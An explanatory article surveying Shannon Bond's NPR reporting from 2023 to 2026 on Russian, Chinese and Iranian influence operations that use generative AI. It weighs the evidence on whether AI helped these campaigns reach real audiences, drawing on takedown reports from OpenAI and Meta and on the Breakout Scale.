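# Shannon Bond's reporting on foreign influence operations that use generative AI

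## Shannon Bond's reporting and the operations it follows

Shannon Bond is a correspondent at NPR, the American public radio network, and covers how technology, politics, power and influence intersect. Bond joined NPR in 2019 after 11 years as a reporter and editor at the Financial Times, and at first covered Silicon Valley's largest companies for the network's business desk, according to KRCU's profile page, *Shannon Bond*. Bond regularly reports on covert campaigns in which people acting for Russia, China or Iran pose as somebody else online to sway opinion abroad. In 2024, generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images, audio or video on request, became central to that coverage. Since then, Bond has repeatedly examined whether the software wins these campaigns a new audience. Most of the answers come from the company investigators, academics and intelligence officials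 Bond quotes.

Some of this work appeared in "Untangling Disinformation," an NPR series on how widespread disinformation is and on efforts to overcome it. Foreign operations were one of several topics in the series. In June 2024, its index page listed a story on OpenAI's first removal of influence operations alongside stories on robocalls with a cloned voice of President Biden, the bankruptcy of the website Gateway Pundit and a dubious flyer at a migrant camp in Mexico.

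### The reporting before AI was central

Bond's 2023 coverage makes a useful baseline because AI hardly figures in it. In *A look at Russia's information war on Ukraine* (2023), a radio conversation a year into the invasion, Bond said Russia was using state-backed media, fake accounts on Facebook and Twitter, forged documents, and manipulated videos and images. Bond described the strategy as putting out a lot of material and seeing what broke through. One claim that did was a conspiracy theory about secret Ukrainian bioweapons, supposedly funded by Washington, which gained traction on right-wing American media, including Fox News. A Russian claim could therefore find an American audience without ChatGPT if established broadcasters picked it up.

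That August, Bond reported that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had acted against a huge Chinese network and a persistent Russian one. *Meta says Chinese, Russian influence operations are among the biggest it's taken down* (2023) mentions AI only in passing, in a reference to computer-generated news anchors who promoted the Chinese Communist Party. Bond's *Meta warns that China is stepping up its online social media influence operations* (2023) reports that by the end of November Meta had removed five networks from China that year, and that it ranked China third, behind Russia and Iran, as a source of foreign influence operations.

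### A guide to the main articles

These are the main pieces under Bond's byline since then:

- 15 May 2024, *U.S. elections face more threats from foreign actors and artificial intelligence*: a Senate hearing at which Marco Rubio, then a senator, asked who would tell voters that a fake video was fake.
- 31 May 2024, *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations tied to Russia, China and Israel*: OpenAI's first report of this kind, on five operations that had found little audience.
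- 6 June 2024, *Russian propaganda in 2024 includes deepfakes, sham websites and social media swarms*: a survey of Russian efforts aimed at American voters, European elections and the Paris Olympics.
- 9 July 2024, *U.S. says Russian bot farm used AI to impersonate Americans*: the Justice Department's account of nearly a thousand fake profiles on X.
- 3 September 2024, *China is pushing divisive political messages online using fake U.S. voters*: findings by the research company Graphika on Chinese accounts that claimed to belong to American voters and soldiers.
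- 23 September 2024, *U.S. officials say Russia is embracing AI for its election influence efforts*: an intelligence briefing that also dealt with Iran and China.
- 1 November 2024, *Fake videos from Russian propagandists aim to raise tensions ahead of Election Day*: a staged video of supposed illegal voting in Georgia, the work of a Russian operation that researchers call Storm-1516.
- 21 December 2024, *How AI deepfakes polluted elections in 2024*: a review of the year, in which the wave of deceptive fakes that many had feared did not arrive.
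- 5 June 2025, *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries*: a later OpenAI report, with four of its ten cases probably Chinese.
- 23 October 2026, *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms*: Russian operations, Storm-1516 among them, before the US midterm elections.

Among these articles, Bond's September 2024 briefing story covers Iran most fully. In it, officials said that Iran had used AI to write social media posts and fake news articles in English and Spanish. Juliana Kim wrote NPR's two August 2024 stories on Iranian operations, *Microsoft detects fake news sites linked to Iran* and *OpenAI says Iranian group using ChatGPT tried to sow division*.

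### What counts as an influence operation

According to Bond's May 2024 article on OpenAI's first report, the company defines an influence operation as an attempt to "manipulate public opinion or influence political outcomes" by people who hide who they are or what they want.

Such an operation differs from ordinary propaganda because it conceals who is behind it. RT, the Russian state broadcaster, argues Moscow's case under its own name, which alone does not meet the definition. The bot farm of July 2024 qualifies because its profiles posed as Americans, while the Justice Department alleged that an RT editor had organized it. An AI video of Suharto, Indonesia's long-dead dictator, endorsing a party's candidates is not such an operation, since the party's deputy chairman posted it openly.

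The definition does not require a government to be involved, either. One of the five operations in OpenAI's first report traced back to Stoic, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv. The material also does not have to be false or effective. A campaign that nobody reads is still an influence operation, so the number of operations does not show how many people they reached.

### Spamouflage and Doppelganger

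Spamouflage is a sprawling Chinese network of fake accounts that post pro-Beijing messages and attack Beijing's critics. Researchers at Graphika first identified it in 2019. The name refers to the accounts' habit of camouflaging political posts among random videos and pictures. The network is also called Dragonbridge, Taizi Flood and Empire Dragon, according to the trade publication CyberScoop. Meta holds Chinese law enforcement responsible. In 2023 the company reported links to individuals associated with law enforcement but, as Bond noted, gave no further detail on how it had made the connection. Meta bases its attributions on technical signals and on behavior such as posting times and language patterns. It gave more detail on why it treated scattered clusters of accounts as one operation. They shared internet infrastructure, odd headlines, misspellings and posting patterns, and they published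 hundreds of identical comments that seemed to come from a numbered list. The network worked across more than 50 websites. Its operators might plant an article on a small forum in Nigeria or Australia, then try to spread the link on the large platforms.

Doppelganger is a Russian operation that aims to erode support for Ukraine. It builds copies of real news websites and spreads its messages through fake accounts and paid Facebook advertisements. Its operators have imitated The Guardian, Der Spiegel, The Washington Post and Fox News, and have posed as NATO and the French Foreign Ministry. EU DisinfoLab identified the campaign in 2022, and Meta attributed it to a Russian public relations firm and a Russian IT company. In March 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned Social Design Agency, Structura and the founders of both companies. Bond reported that, according to the Treasury, the companies had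 carried out the campaign at the direction of Russia's presidential administration. The Justice Department took action against the operation that September, and the Atlantic Council (2024), a Washington think tank, noted that some of the sites had been promoted with AI-generated advertisements.

### Takedown reports and who can see what

Much of the public evidence about these networks comes from takedown reports, in which companies describe accounts or networks they removed for running influence operations or other abuse. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), for instance, describes a campaign the company named "Data Center Bandwagon." OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, probably Chinese, whose users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for social media content opposing new data centers in the United States.

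The words "or other abuse" matter when counting cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the report behind Bond's June 2025 article, covers ten cases, which include cyber threats, deceptive employment schemes and a probable scam from Cambodia as well as influence operations. The article's photo caption describes all ten as influence operations, but its body distinguishes between them.

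Each kind of investigator works from different evidence. An AI developer can read a propaganda post alongside the prompt that produced it, and sometimes internal paperwork that a social network would not have, such as the performance review that one Chinese team had ChatGPT write about its own campaign. The developer cannot directly see what happens once a user copies the text elsewhere. OpenAI found that another China-linked group had used ChatGPT on correspondence addressed to a US senator but, Bond reported, could not independently confirm whether anyone had sent it.

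A social media company such as Meta, by contrast, can examine the accounts, their followers and the reactions to each post on its own services, but it can't directly see the tool that wrote the post. Outside researchers, such as those at Graphika and Clemson University, work mainly from public posts and view counts across many platforms. They depend partly on the operators' mistakes. In Graphika's 2024 report, for example, some accounts posing as American voters occasionally posted in Chinese.

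Even governments, which have legal powers that these investigators lack, can have incomplete information about an operation. In the bot farm case, the Justice Department seized two domain names and described a project run by a Russian intelligence officer. But Bond wrote that it was unclear how many people had followed or interacted with the fake accounts, and X did not respond to a request for comment.

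Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta each contributed evidence about an Iranian operation in 2024. Microsoft had already reported some of its websites under the name Storm-2035. OpenAI then found ChatGPT accounts used to generate long articles and short comments in English and Spanish. It traced the articles to five websites and the comments to more than a dozen fake personas on X and one on Instagram. OpenAI shared its findings, and Meta confirmed the Instagram account's Iranian connection, according to OpenAI's *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024). In its first notice on the case, *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024), OpenAI said it had seen no sign of a meaningful audience.

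In the November 2023 article, Bond reported that in July the US government had stopped sharing information with Meta about foreign election interference. A federal judge had barred agencies from communicating with platforms about most content. By November the order was on hold while the Supreme Court heard the case, but its chilling effect continued.

### Measuring how far an operation spreads

Reach is the number of people outside an operation's own fake accounts who see its material. Authentic engagement is replies, shares and likes from real people. Raw totals can badly overstate both. Meta removed more than 8,600 Facebook and Instagram accounts, pages and groups in the 2023 Spamouflage case. Together they had about 561,000 followers, but many of those followers were fake. The operators appeared to have bought pages from spammers in Vietnam and Bangladesh, who had filled them with bot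 followers. One such page switched abruptly from lingerie advertisements in Chinese to posts in English about riots in Kazakhstan. Authentic engagement can also be hostile. Real people who replied to Spamouflage posts quite often did so to say the account was fake.

Ben Nimmo, whom Bond quotes in many of these stories, told reporters in August 2024 that there is a big difference between an operation that posts online and one that becomes influential by reaching an audience (Axios, *OpenAI deactivates ChatGPT accounts linked to Iranian disinformation operation*, 2024). He was among the Graphika researchers who first identified Spamouflage, then led threat intelligence at Meta, and by 2024 was principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team.

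Nimmo also devised the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, published in 2020. Outsiders rarely know what an operation is trying to achieve, so they cannot easily judge whether it succeeded. *The Breakout Scale* proposes that they instead compare operations by observable spread: how many platforms the material appears on, how many communities it enters, and who repeats it. The invented example in the table starts with a covert operator who poses as a nurse and posts a forged memo stating that a city hospital will turn residents away to free beds for foreign soldiers.

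| Category | What places an operation there | The forged memo |
|---|---|---|
| One | It spreads within one community on one platform | Members of one Facebook group against military aid pass it around |
| Two | It spreads in one community across several platforms, or in several communities on one platform | The same activists copy it to X and Telegram |
| Three | It spreads on several platforms and reaches several communities | Parents' groups and patients' groups share it on Facebook, X and TikTok |
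| Four | Mainstream media amplify it beyond social media | A regional newspaper reports the memo as real |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it | A candidate for parliament reads it aloud at a rally |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | The health ministry suspends the hospital's contract |

An operation can skip categories. If the fake nurse had urged readers to attack the hospital, the operation would have belonged in Category Six from the first post, whatever its audience. The scale also counts journalists' coverage, which can move an operation into Category Four. Nimmo argued for making reporters, policymakers and celebrities more aware that operators may target them.

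The scale gives a rough idea of probable impact but does not directly measure whether anyone changed their mind. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* accepts it for campaigns that seek to go viral but finds it limited for those that do not depend on wide exposure. For example, members of the China-linked group with the senator's correspondence posed as journalists and analysts to collect intelligence, and they could have succeeded without the operation rising above Category One.

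## The view that AI produces more content but not a larger audience

In Bond's 2024 and 2025 stories, the main explanation for why AI-assisted operations stay small comes from Ben Nimmo of OpenAI. In Bond's May 2024 article on the company's first report, he acknowledged that AI lets operators produce more and translate better, but said it doesn't solve their main problem, which is distribution. An account with a dozen followers doesn't gain more just by switching from broken to fluent English. Its operator still needs a way to put material in front of people "in a way that seems credible."

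Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, make the same argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They write that generative AI lowers the cost of making false material but not the cost of distributing it, and that any extra material competes for the same audience. Jackson and Conroy (2024), in *Apocalypse later?*, give the example of political text messages. Many people considered these a success in the 2020 US campaign, but by 2024 voters received so many that they had begun to treat them like spam. Some of the experts Jackson and Conroy consulted saw an exception in emergencies, when many rumors can spread before reporters have time to check them.

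Nimmo warned that the limit might not last. "This is not the time for complacency," he said, because operations that had failed for years could suddenly break out if nobody was looking for them. In OpenAI's full report, *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), he wrote that this would most likely happen if journalists, influencers or politicians amplified an operation without realizing it. His argument therefore describes what these operators lacked in 2024 and would not apply to one who reached people through somebody else's audience.

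### Five operations and their audiences

The report covered five operations whose accounts OpenAI had banned over three months. It nicknamed two of them: Bad Grammar, a previously unreported Russian network, and Zero Zeno, run by the Israeli firm Stoic.

| Operation | What its operators used OpenAI's tools for | Response from real people | Breakout Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Grammar (Russia) | Debugging code for automatic posting on Telegram; short political comments in Russian and English | Very few comments received any likes or replies | 1 |
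| Doppelganger (Russia) | Comments in five languages; translating and editing articles; turning articles into Facebook posts | On the meme site 9GAG, 15 to 200 downvotes for a typical post, against 5 to 10 upvotes that came mainly from its own accounts | 2 |
| Spamouflage (China) | Comments and articles in several languages; debugging website code; analyzing social media posts | No high engagement anywhere; OpenAI's investigators were the only visible viewers of some posts | 2 |
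| International Union of Virtual Media (Iran) | Writing and proofreading articles in English and French; headlines and website tags | 10 followers on TikTok, 76 and 274 on two Russian social networks | 2 |
| Zero Zeno (Israel) | Articles and comments; names and biographies for invented people | Little or no engagement; one YouTube channel had a single video with no views | 2 |

OpenAI concluded that its tools had not meaningfully increased any operation's audience, but it had no versions of the campaigns run without AI for comparison. Still, the audience figures are so low that AI could have added little to them. The figures for Zero Zeno are less reliable because Meta and X had already disabled many of its accounts before OpenAI investigated.

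The evidence also supports the other half of Nimmo's view, that AI raises output. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), a summary of the report, all five groups produced more text, with fewer language errors, than their staff could have alone. Some of that text was used to fake an audience. One Spamouflage account on X attacked Cai Xia, a Chinese dissident, and received ten replies, all from accounts that posted the operation's own material. Typical Doppelganger posts on X had around 1,000 shares but no likes or replies, so OpenAI suspected that fake accounts were sharing them.

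None of the five operations relied on AI alone. Spamouflage accounts posted fluent machine-written comments, then went back to clumsy English apparently written by a person. Doppelganger combined new comments with years-old memes. Nimmo told reporters that the operators were mixing AI and human writing.

The operators also kept making mistakes. A Doppelganger account put an AI-written caption about Ukraine on a video about Gaza, then posted it in 9GAG's channel for motor vehicles, where it got 11 upvotes and 93 downvotes. The operators of Bad Grammar, a Russian campaign, posted messages in which ChatGPT had refused their request. Their fake American personas sometimes took opposite sides under the same Telegram post, and one of the channels they replied to most often belonged to a supposed conservative veteran whom Meta had already traced to an Iranian operation.

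### Meta's report and the case of Stoic

Meta published its findings a day before OpenAI did. *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024) described six new covert networks and reported seeing no new AI tactics that would make them harder for Meta to disrupt. Mike Dvilyanski, Meta's head of threat investigations, said AI perhaps let operators work faster or in greater volume but hadn't really affected detection, according to NDTV's *Meta Identifies Networks Pushing Deceptive Content Likely Generated By AI*.

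Bond wrote that OpenAI's conclusion echoed Meta's. The two are similar, but Meta mainly reported that AI had not made networks harder to catch, while OpenAI reported that AI had not helped them gain an audience. The findings are connected because Meta removed many of the networks before they could build a following.

OpenAI and Meta both investigated Stoic. OpenAI saw the firm's operators generate comments, articles and invented people. Meta found the resulting accounts posing as Jewish students, African Americans and "concerned" citizens, mainly for readers in the United States and Canada. The accounts left comments, some of them probably AI-written, under posts by news organizations and politicians. Many comments were unrelated to the posts, and real users often replied that they were propaganda.

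Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts, 32 Instagram accounts, 11 pages and a group. About 500 accounts followed the pages and about 2,000 followed the Instagram accounts, even though the operators appeared to have bought likes and followers from Vietnam. Meta then banned Stoic and sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

A Bangladeshi network in the same report had a far larger following, about 3.4 million accounts. It ran 98 Facebook pages, some under the names of real news organizations, and had links to people in the country's then-ruling party. Meta did not say how many of the followers were genuine. Still, the comparison favors Nimmo's view, because Meta did not mention AI in describing the network.

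### Why operators keep trying

In Bond's June 2024 article on Russian propaganda, Andy Carvin, managing editor of the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, offered a reason why governments keep paying for influence operations even if most fail. He compared Russia to a manufacturer that makes cheap goods in the hope that one gadget becomes "the popular toy of the season," even if all the others flop.

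Bond reports that Russian operators ran sham news sites with names like D.C. Weekly, the Boston Times and Election Watch. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, linked 167 sites posing as local American news publishers to a former Florida deputy sheriff who now lives in Moscow. Researchers told Bond that many known operations had not reached large audiences and that AI had not yet made them more convincing.

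Carvin's argument limits what Nimmo's can prove. Suppose that one fake in a thousand catches on. An operator who makes a hundred will probably have no successes, while one who uses AI to make ten thousand can expect about ten, even though AI hasn't improved the odds of any single fake. This holds only if the extra fakes don't crowd one another out, and Kapoor and Narayanan's point about limited attention suggests that they might. But in either case, one would see a string of failed campaigns until a fake caught on.

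In 2023, a Russian operation that Microsoft calls Storm-1679 made *Olympics Has Fallen*, a feature-length film disguised as a Netflix documentary. It used an AI imitation of Tom Cruise's voice to disparage the leaders of the International Olympic Committee. The film was expensive but did no better than cheap attempts. Microsoft's *Russian influence efforts converge on 2024 Paris Olympic Games* (2024) describes its makers as more skilled than those behind most influence campaigns.

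Pro-Kremlin Telegram channels promoted the film, which was publicized with fake five-star reviews attributed to The New York Times and the BBC. The operators also tricked American celebrities into recording clips on Cameo, a site that sells personal video messages, and edited advertisements for the film into the clips. Nevertheless, Microsoft's *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations* (2024) concluded two months later that Storm-1679 had repeatedly used generative AI "to little effect."

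In that August report, Microsoft wrote that nearly all the groups it followed had tried to use AI in their operations, but that many had since gone back to older methods, such as simple edits, real footage with a false description, and trusted logos on false stories. Microsoft had already predicted in April that the simplest manipulations would probably have the most impact.

Microsoft's *Russian US election interference targets support for Ukraine after slow start*, a summary of the April report, notes that AI material sometimes fools audiences. Fake audio worked better than fake video, and fake private phone calls worked better than fake public speeches. False messages spread more easily during a crisis, and imitations of little-known people fooled more listeners than imitations of world leaders. By these criteria, a film narrated in the imitated voice of one of the world's most famous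 actors was a poor choice.

### The deepfakes of the 2024 elections

Bond's December 2024 review found that the feared wave of deceptive, targeted AI fakes in that year's elections "didn't really materialize." In many countries the most visible AI material was memes and other content whose makers did not hide its origin, and politicians often shared it openly. Fears had centered on deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, audio or video of events that never happened. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at the University of California, Berkeley, described to Bond the nightmare of a "bombshell" fake released within a day of the vote.

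The best-known exception came in January, when thousands of New Hampshire voters got a call that imitated President Biden's voice and told them to skip the state's primary. A Democratic consultant had commissioned the call and said the aim was to warn people about AI.

Two of Bond's sources qualified this view. Zeve Sanderson of New York University said that researchers still lacked a rigorous picture of who had used AI at scale and for what, and that some uses may have been harder to detect. Farid did not think the fakes had changed the outcome of the election, but he thought they had affected people's thinking and expected this to continue.

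Kapoor and Narayanan examined the same year using all 78 examples in a WIRED magazine database of AI-made political content in elections around the world. They first judged whether each example was meant to deceive. They counted a faked statement by a candidate as deceptive, but not a parody, an openly AI-translated speech or an unintended chatbot error. They then estimated what each deceptive item would have cost to make without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor.

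Half of the 78 cases involved no intent to deceive. Candidates or their supporters used AI to campaign in 22 cases, and in 19 of those they seemed to intend only to improve their materials. Four of the deceptive cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which left 35 deceptive political cases. Every deceptive item could have been made without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. One video in the database turned out to involve a hired actor and no AI.

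Kapoor and Narayanan also explained why crude fakes do well. False political stories mostly succeed with people who already agree with them, and those people don't need a polished video. In the US election, the News Literacy Project, an educational nonprofit, found conventional fakes seven times as often as AI-made ones. The two researchers thought their account applied best to close races in polarized countries, where voters already have as much partisan material as they want.

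The study is limited as evidence about covert foreign operations. The two researchers acknowledged that WIRED's list may have missed many cases, although a separate German Marshall Fund count over a longer period found only 133. The researchers did not measure how many people saw each item. Their cost estimate also fits a single video better than the thousands of short comments that a network like Spamouflage posts in several languages, where AI saves far more labor. OpenAI's engagement figures are better evidence about that kind of work.

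### Sneer Review

By June 2025 Chinese operators were using ChatGPT for much more than comments. Of the ten cases in the report that Bond covered that month, OpenAI classed six as influence activity, at least in part, according to the report's headings. It called one of the four probably Chinese cases Sneer Review, and Bond's account allows a reader to follow how its operators worked:

1. They had ChatGPT write short comments in English, Chinese and Urdu, which they posted on TikTok, X, Reddit, Facebook and other sites. Some praised the Trump administration for dismantling the US Agency for International Development and others criticized it. Another set attacked a Taiwanese game in which players try to defeat the Chinese Communist Party.
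2. In many cases they generated the replies to their own posts as well, so that a visitor would seem to have come across a real discussion.
3. After producing the critical comments about the game, they had ChatGPT write a long article claiming that it had met with a widespread backlash.
4. They used ChatGPT to write a performance review that described in detail how they had set up and run the operation. OpenAI compared it with the accounts' behavior on social media and found a close match.

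In the third step, the operators try to get around the distribution problem by making a few fake accounts look like public opinion. This would work if a real publication repeated the story. The performance review suggests that such campaigns also persist without readers because employees can describe their work to a boss whether or not anyone saw it.

Nimmo told reporters that the operations had mostly been caught early and hadn't reached large audiences of real people. "Better tools don't necessarily mean better outcomes," he said. There were partial exceptions. OpenAI placed Sneer Review at the low end of Category Three, higher than any of the 2024 group, though most of its engagement was fake, according to The Day After AI's *OpenAI Report Reveals Surge in Global AI Misuse, Urges Stronger Industry Action*. A few months earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025)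 had described a Chinese group that got anti-American articles into mainstream Latin American news outlets, which had the readers that Nimmo said most operators lacked.

### The Chinese clusters of 2026

Two years after its first report, OpenAI was still finding operations with almost no audience. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The people behind "Data Center Bandwagon," the campaign against new US data centers, likely worked for a private technology company with Chinese provincial governments as clients. They posed as Americans on X and posted comments and comic strips about rising electricity bills alongside links to genuine news stories.

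The second group, "Tech and Tariffs," produced cartoons and comments that criticized US trade and technology policy. Its operators specified that the cartoons should show President Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. OpenAI also linked the group to accounts on X that falsely claimed hackers had obtained ChatGPT users' data.

OpenAI placed the Data Center Bandwagon activity in Category One. It saw little or no engagement with most of the posts and no evidence that the team had found an audience, even though the team had used ChatGPT to help with reports on distribution. One report was a plan to combine ordinary posts with paid advertisements on Facebook, test different topics and audiences, and keep backup accounts ready in case Facebook removed the first ones.

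Bond contributed reporting to NPR's coverage of these findings, part of a broader story about claims that China was financing opponents of data centers. In WNYC's version of the story, *The theory taking the rich by storm*, Nimmo said the debate had existed before the operation tried to interfere in it. A Gallup poll had found that 71% of Americans somewhat or strongly opposed data centers in their communities. In Michigan Public's version (2026), the researcher Darren Linvill said the people talking about data centers were real people with real opinions, though he could not rule out secret Chinese payments to some of them.

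By August, AI had become so common that its use was a poor predictor of how well an operation would do. Every influence network described in Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) used it in some form. One Russian network invented a think tank, the International Burke Institute, and gave its fictitious people AI-generated photographs, videos and biographies. After spending about $6,400 on advertising, the network had roughly 200 followers on Facebook and another 200 on Instagram. Other networks drew much larger audiences that summer. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that a set of Iran-linked meme accounts had about 79,400 Instagram followers.

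## The view that AI-assisted operations can reach large audiences

On 23 October 2026, Bond reported for NPR on a fake video that had drawn hundreds of thousands of views in a day. The article covered Russian efforts to sway voters before the US midterm elections. The operators fabricated claims about Democratic candidates, impersonated news outlets and used AI to alter videos of celebrities. According to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026), the celebrity fakes had been circulating for weeks by then.

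OpenAI and Meta had also recently described operations with more reach than most of those they found in 2024. These cases show that operations that use AI can find an audience, but whether AI is the reason varies from case to case.

### The path of one Storm-1516 video

Storm-1516 stages videos with actors and spreads the claims through influencers with large followings. In the week of Bond's article, its operators made a baseless accusation against a Democratic candidate for the US Senate. Bond traced how it spread:

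1. On Tuesday, 20 October, an account on X posted two videos. The account was a month old and had few followers. Its profile gave a US location, but X had flagged that the user might be connecting through a proxy, which can hide where someone is.
2. Fifteen accounts shared the post immediately. Darren Linvill, co-director of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, flagged them as bots.
3. About 12 hours later, three X accounts with large followings shared one of the videos in new posts of their own. Researchers said these accounts had amplified Storm-1516's stories before.
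4. Other accounts reshared those posts in replies to politicians and journalists.
5. One of the two videos had about 857,000 views within 24 hours, according to Alethea, a threat intelligence company.
6. By late Wednesday X had suspended the original account and one of the three large ones. The other two large accounts had taken down their posts.

A new account and 15 bots could hardly have produced that total alone. Most of the views probably came through the large accounts, though Bond gave no breakdown. One of the three had solicited paid partnerships on X. Linvill said Russian operators increasingly pay influencers, much as a shoe company would, because influencers are part of their own audience and know what it wants to hear. Bond did not report that anyone had paid for these posts.

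Graphika judged that the operators had likely used AI earlier, when they made the videos, and Linvill described face-swapping as a hallmark of Storm-1516. In a face swap, an actor performs the script on camera, and software then replaces the actor's face with another that follows the same expressions and head movements. This lets the operators hide the actor's identity or make the speaker look like somebody else.

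MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes videos aimed at two Democratic Senate candidates. Linvill thought they probably came from Storm-1516 because the accounts that shared them had also shared its earlier material. One video imitated a newscast and showed pictures of a candidate's former staff, including a former intern who told the AP that the claims attributed to her were made up. Hany Farid, by then at Dartmouth College, thought the makers of both videos had probably used AI, but he called the newscast a "fairly low-tech fake." X removed the first posts, but copies were still online on 27 October, some with hundreds of shares.

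The video that Bond traced spread well beyond the operation's own accounts, although its view count doesn't measure how many people watched to the end or believed it. AI probably wasn't the main reason it spread, because Storm-1516 was already staging videos and passing them to influencers before the 2024 election. This fits Nimmo's argument that distribution is the hard part, since AI helped the operation create a convincing speaker but it relied on influencers to reach an audience. The case also largely supports his warning about influencers who unwittingly amplify an operation, although a paid influencer may have a fair idea of what the client wants.

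### Beliefs, anger and turnout

Linvill doubts that these videos change anyone's mind. He told Bond that "it is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever," but that an operation can reinforce what people already believe. He said Storm-1516 builds on stories that Americans are already telling one another.

Lisa Kaplan, the founder of Alethea, compared Russia to a "dark money PAC," a political group that pays for advertising without revealing its donors. In the last days of a campaign, she said, the operators try to provoke anger or fear more than to shape voters' views, which may affect who turns out to vote.

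If they are right, an operation can look for an already sympathetic audience, such as a partisan influencer's followers, and doesn't need to win over people who disagree with it. A view count would then be a poor guide to the operation's effect. A million views might change nothing if the viewers were certain to vote anyway, while fewer views could matter more if they came from angry people who were unsure whether to vote.

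Neither Linvill nor Kaplan gave Bond a measurement of such an effect. Kaplan said one would want to know whether the messages move people. Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, takes a similar position in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026). She accepts that generative AI can improve foreign campaigns in both quantity and quality, but treats their influence on public opinion as unsettled.

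Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said that foreign governments were clearly trying to influence voters, but that he had seen no indication that they could interfere with the mechanics of an election or intended to. A fake video may change how somebody votes, or whether they vote, but it doesn't alter a ballot or a count.

Researchers told Bond that they expected Storm-1516 and other groups to turn to voting and ballot processing around election day. In 2024 Storm-1516 had already posted a video that purported to show someone tearing up ballots for Donald Trump. Such a video doesn't affect any real ballots, but people who believe it may stop trusting the election result.

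Himes and Senator Mark Warner, also a Democrat, had seen a recent classified report on foreign meddling. They said it showed that Russia opposed candidates of either party who had backed Ukraine. Linvill also thought Ukraine was Russia's main concern. He said the same operators had used these methods in half a dozen other countries, all in Europe, over the previous six months.

### The forged instruction to Peruvian schools

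Two weeks before Bond's article, OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind two campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. OpenAI named them "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines" in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*. Bond's colleague Huo Jingnan covered the findings in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

The Russian operators worked in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. By their own account, in May 2026 they posed as a regional education authority in Lima and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a Ukrainian nationalist movement before and during the Second World War. Many nationalists admire him, but he is hated in Poland because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews.

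The Peruvian outlet Extra reported that one school had held such an event. A Polish news report about it then prompted a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera. The operators' method was unusually effective because, once a school acted on the forged instruction, journalists had a real event to report and readers in Poland had a real reason to be angry.

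OpenAI placed the operation in Category Five of the Breakout Scale, the first it has disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The rating is based on the politician's response and does not include an estimate of how many people saw the story.

OpenAI also warned against taking the operators' internal reports at face value because the operators claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with. The school story has better support, since OpenAI found matching articles in the Peruvian and Polish press. Those articles confirm that the event happened and drew a reaction, but they are weaker evidence that the email caused it, a claim that comes mainly from the operators.

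Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that some of the group's false claims other than the school story spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. The operators had used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online.

Even so, AI seems to explain little of the operation's reach. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, and less often to produce fakes. They also ran the Social Research Center, a supposed research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India. Local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, wrote much of its material. OpenAI compared the center to a Russian operation that posed as an independent news outlet in 2020, well before ChatGPT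 existed. Linvill said the operators used ChatGPT as a shortcut, as many office workers do, and that this helped get them caught.

Another Russian front had far less success with a similar design. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) examined the International Burke Institute, the invented think tank that also appeared in Meta's August report. Its website listed world-famous scholars as experts. OpenAI checked a sample of 36 articles and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, sometimes with the wrong author's name.

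The operators used ChatGPT to write posts that promoted the site. Most of the posts got few views, although related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category Three. Both fronts used AI in a supporting role, so AI does not explain the difference in their results. The operation in Peru did better because a school, reporters and a politician spread its story.

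### Seven invented authors

The Iranian campaign is stronger evidence of AI's contribution. Its operators invented seven authors and used ChatGPT to polish long English articles, mostly about the US-Iran war, and to write pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under those names at about a dozen outlets, published between July 2025 and October 2026, or six or seven a month. OpenAI thought the campaign looked like the work of a commercial firm for hire, but couldn't identify the firm.

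Most of the outlets were small or midsize. One had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook, but far fewer people may have opened any given article. The total of almost 100 includes republished pieces, so the operators wrote fewer than that.

The same operators generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies. Bot Mutiny reported that OpenAI put the articles in Category Four and the comments in Category Two. This is one of the most useful comparisons in any of the cases because the operators and the AI tool stayed the same, but only the articles appeared in an outlet that already had readers.

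So far this supports Nimmo. But the operators first had to get published, and AI seems to have helped with that. Linvill told Huo that it gave them language that "looked and felt and read authentic" enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thought a similar Iranian operation would have struggled much more a few years earlier.

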